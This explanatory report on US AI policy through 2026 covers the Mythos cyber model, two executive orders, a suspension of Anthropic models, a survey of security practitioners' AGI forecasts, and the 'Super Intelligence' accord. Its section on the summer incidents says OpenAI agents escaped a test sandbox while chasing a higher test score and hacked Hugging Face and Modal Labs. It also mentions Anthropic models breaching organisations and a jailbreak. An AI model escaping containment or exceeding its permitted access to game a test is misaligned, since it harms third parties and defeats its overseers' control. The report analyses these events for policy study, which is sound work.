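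On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei, even though the government was fighting his company in court. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), one official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, while another complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Two days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was already using the model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

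Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, contrasted these moves with earlier remarks by Vance, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. The contrast is real, but not all three men changed their minds, and the column quoted nothing new from Kratsios.

Vance changed his public tone most clearly. After dismissing safety worries in Paris, he told reporters on 19 May 2026 that the technology "does have some downsides" and that the administration wanted to protect people as well as win the race (Fortune, 2026). But he had already told Ross Douthat in 2025 that he feared for the country's cybersecurity. Mythos made that fear urgent, and may not have otherwise changed his opinion of AI.

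Michael had treated AI mainly as something for the Pentagon to buy. In May, according to MeriTalk, he called Mythos a "national security moment" and said, "We've never seen this before." He still said Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor, but he treated the defense of government networks as a separate matter from the contract.

Sacks, who had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, said on his podcast that Mythos was not an existential threat if everyone used AI to improve their defenses. But Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months or so", and that the United States had to strengthen its systems now.

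Hassett changed his position within days. He first said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", but after other officials objected, he denied that anyone wanted a large new bureaucracy. Bessent became the most influential supporter of government review, but he had no well-known earlier position on frontier models, so his support can't be counted as a change of mind.

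### What hacking says about AGI

None of these officials linked Mythos to AGI in their reported remarks. An official can have good reason to fear an AI that breaks into bank networks even if it can do nothing else, and that fear can be entirely separate from the belief that AGI is near. Within months of calling AGI "overhyped", for example, Sacks expected dangerous Chinese models.

Mythos was still some evidence that AGI might be near. Suppose an official puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio:

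$$\frac{\text{chance of seeing such a model if AGI is near}}{\text{chance of seeing it if AGI is far off}}.$$

If she thinks such a model is twice as likely to exist if AGI is near as if it isn't, her odds become 2 to 4, and her estimate rises to 33 percent. But hacking, like programming, suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the results. If she thinks good AI hackers would have arrived about now either way, such a model may be only 1.2 times as likely if AGI is near, and her estimate rises to 23 percent, though the case for protecting hospitals is equally strong at either number.

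People who hear about Mythos may also conclude that all the companies' warnings deserve more attention. That is reasonable for the warnings about cyber attacks, which Amodei and others had made for years, but less reasonable for their other forecasts.

### Executive Order 14409

After the bank meeting, officials argued for weeks about whether to review models before release and who should review them. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models. The centre published the agreements, then took the web page down days later without explanation. Some officials wanted national security agencies to do the testing instead.

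The White House invited company heads to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying in. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that Sacks had called Trump that morning to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. One source said the order was "just something doomers wanted", although it was mostly about protecting government computers from hackers.

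Politico published the draft the next day. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked one. The main change was that companies would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier version. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group opposed to heavy regulation, had pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to examine at any one time under a 90-day review and two under a 30-day review.

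The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review as follows:

1. Within 60 days, agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
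3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before letting "other trusted partners" use it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running things such as power grids and banks can fix their systems early.

Just Security pointed out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and they may then have it to themselves indefinitely. A company could therefore comply fully and still not release the model to the public for a year. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) and articles in other outlets wrongly described the 30 days as a period before public release.

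The rest of the order concerns defense. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share information about software flaws and repair them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding instructions for civilian networks, and the Justice Department to give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI.

Comparing the order with Biden's from 2023 shows how narrow the new concern was.

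| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with a lower limit for biology | Those above a classified score for cyber ability |
| What companies do | Report on training, security and safety tests | Offer early access if they choose |
| Legal basis | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Dangers considered | Biological weapons, cyber attacks, evading human control | Cyber attacks |

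Trump's officials chose to identify dangerous models by measuring what they can do, which is better than guessing from the size of their training runs. But the benchmark would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing biological viruses or automating AI research. The order does not mention AGI, and officials who expected AGI soon would probably have wanted to measure more than hacking.

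### The June suspension

The order says that nothing in its section on models authorises compulsory licensing. This leaves the government's other legal powers unchanged, though Defense One read it as a ban on licensing. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

On 12 June the department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Five senators later wrote to the administration that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, or way of getting round a model's safeguards (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

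The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the government's quarrel with Anthropic cannot fully explain the restrictions.

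This was a much stronger reaction than the voluntary order. Six months earlier Trump had agreed to sell China advanced chips, and now his officials were willing to shut off a leading American product to customers everywhere. That is good evidence that some of them truly feared misuse of the models. They had also bypassed the new review process before it was ready, which shows how little it constrained them.

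### The summer incidents and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

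Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas Mythos attacked in the British tests because the testers told it to. The Hugging Face episode is therefore direct evidence that people can lose control of AI agents, at least for a time. Because OpenAI regained control, the episode is weaker evidence for the permanent loss that Yoshua Bengio and others had warned Congress about.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees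 call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The signatories worried about AI that builds better AI, which is much closer to AGI than the attacks on banks that worried Bessent. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared that process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The signatories also said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

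Unlike the former employees who testified in 2024, the signatories still worked for the companies, and some, including Amodei, ran them. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter was therefore a less daring protest than the number of names suggests, and a rule that slowed every company equally might also suit the companies already in front. But a slowdown would threaten the enormous investments on which the signatories' own wealth depends. The signatories were also too few to show what most employees thought, since Google alone has well over 100,000 employees.

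### The first responses in Congress

Members of Congress had begun to respond in May. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Mythos an "act now problem" and warned that the feud with Anthropic could become a serious liability for national security. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted the president to set up a testing process by executive action, to serve until Congress could pass a law.

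On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to Bessent, Wiles, Lutnick, Kratsios, Marco Rubio and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Mark Warner. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, emphasised his role as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The senators cited OpenAI's escaped agents as a reason the government "cannot be passive", but spent more of the letter on the June suspension. They argued that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. They wrote that shares in one Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the suspension, and that the company OpenAI's agents attacked had used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

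The senators wanted Congress and the administration to write a law with clear standards for frontier models. In the meantime, they asked nine questions, including who decides that a model is too dangerous, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. The 60 days Trump had allowed for designing the review had ended two days earlier. The senators gave the administration 30 days to explain how the review would work.

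## Mid-2026: what 111 security practitioners expect

Most of the evidence about when security officials expect AGI comes from their public statements, but in 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed practitioners confidentially. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports their answers, collected between 30 April and 15 July. The survey opened about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

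### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations to its professional contacts and to people they suggested. It offered $150 for a completed survey, and 111 people finished one, 16 of them in interviews. Of these respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of that group had worked at the Pentagon, about a third at the State Department, and about a third in the Executive Office of the President. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach.

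This was a convenience sample of people IST could reach and persuade to take part, so the percentages do not describe the whole security establishment. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and security officials who never think about AI had little chance of being invited. People who expect AGI late may also be less willing to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* similarly noted that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

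The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the survey and partnered with IST on the project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they alone are responsible for the analysis. A funder is more likely to affect the questions than the answers, and several questions were about catastrophe and loss of control. Six months before anyone answered the survey, IST had also written in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) that AGI and possibly superintelligence "stand to reshape global security".

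### The dates

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a system arriving. The 50 percent year was their best guess.

The median best guess for AGI's arrival was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents guessed 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent guessed 2035 or earlier. At least four in five held the imminence belief, since their best guess fell within ten years. The median respondent was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey.

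That last figure comes from fewer people because seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent year earlier than their 50 percent year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept only those respondents' best guesses. Many experienced officials have never had to forecast this way.

About 89 of the 111 respondents expected AGI by 2035, but another 239 people IST invited did not complete the survey. Among everyone invited, the share expecting AGI by 2035 could range from 25 percent, if all 239 expected it later, to 94 percent, if all 239 agreed with the majority. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey results are not enough to narrow the range, even for this group.

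For superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, the median year was 2038. The median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years, although 2038 is six years after 2032. Both figures can be right, because the median of people's individual gaps need not equal the difference between the two median dates. Three imaginary respondents produce exactly these results:

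| Respondent | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| B | 2032 | 2042 | 10 years |
| C | 2035 | 2038 | 3 years |
| **Median** | **2032** | **2038** | **5 years** |

Twenty respondents, nearly a fifth of the sample, said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument and "AI 2027" both assume that it will. If the 2038 median covers only respondents who named a year, including these twenty would make it later.

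### Warning signs and loss of control

Respondents were divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident. This division matters for Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's advice that intelligence agencies watch for signs that the odds were changing.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent.

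IST's press release wrongly says that 33 percent of respondents expected the scenario. The median respondent gave it a 33 percent probability, and so thought it would probably not happen. According to Mauro, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the numbers do not support this claim either.

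Some of the disagreement may be about what losing control means. The press release describes an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Under a looser definition, the Hugging Face attack that July would already count. Respondents thought a deadly outcome much less likely than a loss of control. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and most gave a lower figure. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The typical respondent must therefore think that AI could escape control without killing millions. Some had in mind a gradual process in which people hand over so much work that they lose the skills to take it back.

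### Thirty-four people

IST gave the most prominence to its finding that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated the figure from two questions, which asked how likely a catastrophe was by 2050 and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

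Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both. Of these, 45 percent (about 25 people) estimated a risk above their own limit, 16 percent (about nine) estimated one in the same range as their limit, and 39 percent (about 22) estimated one below it. The 61 percent at or above their limit are therefore about 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. The press release doesn't mention that the 61 percent is based on only 56 people. In their discussion, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write that most respondents believe the risk already *exceeds* their threshold, which is not true even of the 56.

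The figure also doesn't measure how worried people are. Someone who sees a 2 percent risk but would accept less than 1 percent is over her limit, while someone who sees a 15 percent risk and would accept 20 percent is under his, even though he thinks disaster is more than seven times as likely. In the survey, 35 percent of respondents would accept less than a 1 percent risk, and 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too unsure to name a limit.

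### Why another panel says 2050

While IST was collecting its answers, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others a similar question. It also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts, 18 years later than the security practitioners' date.

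Much of the difference comes from the definition of AGI. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel also has to agree that it exists. IST's respondents could have in mind a machine about as intelligent as a typical person, regardless of its cost or whether anyone was using it. The same person could therefore answer 2032 to IST and 2045 to the panel without contradiction.

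The panel's date also carries a condition, which makes it look earlier than it is. Its experts gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and 2050 is their median only if that happens. On the same condition, they saw a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Removing the condition gives roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20 \text{ by 2039}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.40 \text{ by 2050}.$$

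The chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional figure is $0.5/0.8 = 62.5$ percent. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Still, the typical panel expert saw about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, while the typical security practitioner saw a 90 percent chance of a less demanding milestone by 2040.

| Group | Asked | Standard | Answer |
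|---|---|---|---|
| 111 US security practitioners | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 |
| AI experts on the forecasting panel | April to May 2026 | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Same as the panel's experts | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
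| 447 strategists and foresight practitioners worldwide | November to December 2025 | AGI | 58 percent expect it by 2036 |

The last row comes from the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, and IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reported the AGI figure. The Atlantic Council's respondents answered before Mythos and worked on many subjects besides AI. A majority still expected AGI within about ten years, but a smaller one than in IST's survey. The difference could be because IST's recruitment favoured people who believed AGI was near, but the later date of its survey could also explain it.

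Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", and the forecasting website Metaculus. They do not mention the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, although two of the four authors work at the institute. The Metaculus question they cite is about "weakly general" AI, an easier standard. In July 2026 Metaculus showed August 2028 for that question and October 2032 for a harder one about the first general AI system, so the choice of definition moved the date by about four years.

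The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In May, with more than seven months left, METR put the figure for an early version of Mythos at 3.1 hours. An official choosing between 2032 and 2050 therefore has some reason to plan for an earlier date than the panel's, but progress on software tasks does not show that AI will soon beat the best lawyers and accountants.

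No one asked a similar group IST's questions in 2022 or 2024, so the survey cannot measure how far opinion in the security community has moved, though several respondents said their own forecasts had shortened in recent months. The Forecasting Research Institute did measure change in its own panel, by asking it twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which are small changes for a period that included Mythos.

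### What the respondents agree on

Respondents agreed on near dates for AGI but disagreed on policy. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Some wanted to win the competition with China, and others wanted to move resources into arms control.

Respondents agreed most about particular uses of AI. Ninety-six percent said that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, a view that doesn't depend on what one thinks about AGI. Respondents were also wary of the kind of AI most of them expected. Asked which of four types of AI to prioritise, only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

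A minority objected to the question itself. One respondent did not think AGI and superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy", and another thought the armed forces could improve their AI without taking a view on when either would arrive. Several suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and other doubters had already made these objections. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal found a similar pattern in a Council on Foreign Relations survey about 2035. Almost all the experts agreed that governments were failing to keep pace, but the future abilities of the best models remained highly uncertain.

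### "The war of 2023"

Many respondents said the institutions they knew did not share their expectations. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". Another complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others described colleagues who assumed they had time to plan and were only starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier.

These respondents were describing other people's beliefs. Most of them work on AI, and specialists in any field tend to think their colleagues neglect it. But their accounts match what Helen Toner told senators in 2024 and what Mark Beall said in 2025. They also suggest why 80 percent of survey respondents can expect AGI by 2035 while departments plan as if it were not coming. Not everyone agreed that the institutions were behind. One respondent thought leaders overestimated what AI could do now and soon, and underestimated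 how hard it was to fit into military equipment.

Respondents also said that the government depended on companies to tell it what AI could do, a complaint that Cybersecurity Dive highlighted. They blamed a shortage of technical staff and the lack of any independent way to test models. If they are right, some of their own dates probably come from the companies too, so the many answers near 2032 are weaker evidence than 111 separate judgements would be.

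## September to December 2026: "Super Intelligence" becomes the official name

About ten weeks after the practitioners' survey closed, Donald Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence needed a new name. He used "superintelligence" for AI that people already had on their phones, although the survey's median date for superintelligence was 2038.

### The speeches at the United Nations

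Trump's main reason for the change, as he explained it to the General Assembly on 22 September, was how the words sound. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that the new name "sounds much better". He wanted it in American government documents and hoped the rest of the world would adopt it. He also mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and said that America led China "by a lot", but said the government would monitor the technology and could use its existing law enforcement powers.

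The next day Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that Washington "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported that earlier in the session the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged countries to cooperate and said that no single nation or actor should dominate AI. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) described this as a clash between the president and the two executives.

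Kratsios was talking about AI in general, but capital letters can't be heard in speech, and both outlets printed his word as "superintelligence". An AI researcher would have thought he was refusing any international control over machines far cleverer than people. Yeni Şafak had to explain to its readers that the term referred to frontier AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already compared the president's label with the phrase's original meaning on the evening of Trump's speech.

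A year earlier, Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in front of the same council. In 2026 he could also say that the government had worked with companies on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses for software flaws. These steps followed the alarm over AI hacking that spring, and Kratsios did not justify them with a forecast of AGI.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump then met Xi Jinping, China's leader. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It said both governments had agreed to the term. The Chinese government said it valued the US use of the term, but its 26 September statement, reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

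The two governments could therefore agree to hold talks without first settling what the talks were about. They also don't need to agree about AGI to use an incident channel. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. OpenAI's agents had shown that summer that such a break-in could happen without an order.

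### What the order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, hours after discussing the risks of AI with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders at lunch. The order is officially titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces its text.

Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, and the president cannot rewrite a statute. Trump assigned only one expense, the cost of publishing the order, which the science office pays.

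Section 3(a) of the order defines "Super Intelligence" using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, summarises this as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. A spam filter meets that definition because it predicts which messages are unwanted, as does a program that predicts when a truck engine will fail. Mondaq concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies the law covers.

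The order also reverses the usual ranking of AGI and superintelligence. Researchers normally consider superintelligence the more advanced of the two, but the order calls existing software "Super Intelligence", and AGI would be a more advanced kind of it. The Pentagon committee that Congress created in 2025 is still legally required to study AGI, so its members may have to write about a future technology whose name sounds less impressive than the official name for existing software.

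The order comes closest to making a claim about AI's abilities in its statement of purpose, where Trump said that today's best systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". He added that they amplify human ingenuity and let Americans do what was previously impossible. This describes AI systems as very good tools for people, and the order gives no date by which the systems might surpass their users.

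### The company accord

On the same day the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, although the president called it morally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

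1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
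4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external checkers and oversees repairs.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors work to common standards, and a regulator can punish a company that breaks them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

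The accord still covers more dangers than the executive order Trump signed in June, which dealt only with cyber attacks. It includes biological and chemical threats, as Biden's 2023 order did, and its promise about unintended hacking deals with a form of loss of control. The signatories also accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which the five Democratic senators had asked for in August.

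By December the companies had agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reproduces a White House statement on a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by 31 January as well. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have the standards they are supposed to check.

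Those at the meeting also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that are relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". So officials were still judging abilities one at a time, as they had with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring.

### The Super Intelligence Force

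On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and their report is due in 120 days, or about 1 February 2027.

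Trump said the Force would keep America ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". The Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the intelligence director would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

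The choice of Clayton, Ferguson and Kupor fits a broad domestic job better than preparations for a military emergency. A president who expected a contest over AGI might well choose an intelligence chief, who can see secret reports on Chinese laboratories and order more. But Clayton had his confirmation hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee only in July. He was much better known as a corporate lawyer and as chairman, during Trump's first term, of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies. That experience suits an accord made of internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

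### The new name in the departments

Agencies adopted the term quickly, mostly for work they were already doing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, said it was updating its communications "as directed".

Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, published a Data and Super Intelligence Strategy. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command will standardise its data, give staff secure AI tools, record every use of AI in a registry and train its workforce. Its "data and super intelligence officer", Demica Reeves, said, "SI is applicable to anyone and everyone." The accompanying plan is dated 1 September, four weeks before the order, so someone probably added the new name to a plan for adopting ordinary AI, most of which would have been familiar to the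 commissioners of 2021.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, its six functions include coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities, acting as the main contact with Clayton's Force and advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January. The memorandum mainly addresses misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to steal money, but they would have trouble charging an AI agent that escaped from a test without anyone's approval.

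Military readers saw the word used in two senses within two days. On 18 November, Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts thought the government's term "more aspirational than accurate". The next day, Croxton used the word in its older sense in a report on the forecasts for 2027. Counting "super intelligence" in federal documents would be a poor way to measure officials' beliefs, because the count would rise hugely after September 2026 and the order alone could account for nearly all of the increase.

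### The definition due in November

The order still allowed a forecast to enter the law in one way. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed legislation with a new definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflected the abilities described in the statement of purpose. He also had to assess whether the new definition should expand or replace the legal definition of AI. There is no public sign that he sent the proposal, but he may have done so privately, since Trump did not ask him to publish it.

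Any definition he chose would have drawbacks. If he kept the present one, the name would still cover spam filters. If he limited "Super Intelligence" to systems that "unlock new forms of creativity", agencies would need a way to test for that, and contracts, grants and reporting rules based on the present definition might need changing. If he required a machine to surpass people in every field, the government would have a precise term for superintelligence but probably nothing yet to apply it to. Only a definition like this last one would require officials to discuss when such a machine might arrive.

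The definition would have to pass Congress, which Democrats won control of in the November elections. Mondaq's commentators thought Kratsios's package might also include an attempt to override state AI laws, which would make the package harder to pass.

Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes a 28 November post in which Trump complained that Shannon Bream, a Fox News host, kept saying "artificial" instead of using the name "Super Intelligence". He claimed that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would "soon be making that term mandatory". In October he had written that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY!"

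The SEC can question companies about the wording of their filings, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and a cost analysis. Companies could also sue on free speech grounds. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details.

### Branding or conviction

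Most of the evidence suggests the new name was branding. Trump said he preferred how it sounded. He signed the order five weeks before an election, when AI was unpopular. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. His officials gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. He kept promoting the name after the election, so he may also simply like it.

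The case that he acted from conviction rests on other things he said and did that autumn. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and told the United Nations that whoever won "SI" would win. He also signed an accord about models that might hack without permission, and put a cabinet-level intelligence official who reports directly to him in charge of the subject. This is good evidence that he considered AI very important but weak evidence that he expected AGI soon, because he attributed the Industrial Revolution comparison to "many", and that revolution took generations.

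His dismissal of the dangers doesn't show whether he thinks superintelligence is near. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the December meeting, notes that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI and says its development cannot be slowed. Someone could hold both views and still expect superintelligence in 2028, if he thought it would obey its owners. Trump has given no date, and neither the order nor the published terms of the accord include one.

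## Did the belief produce racing or caution?

In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever won "SI" would win, and three days later his government announced talks with China about AI. Someone who believes AGI is near could favour either racing China or talking to it. The belief could also have had little effect on what the US government did.

### Three hypotheses

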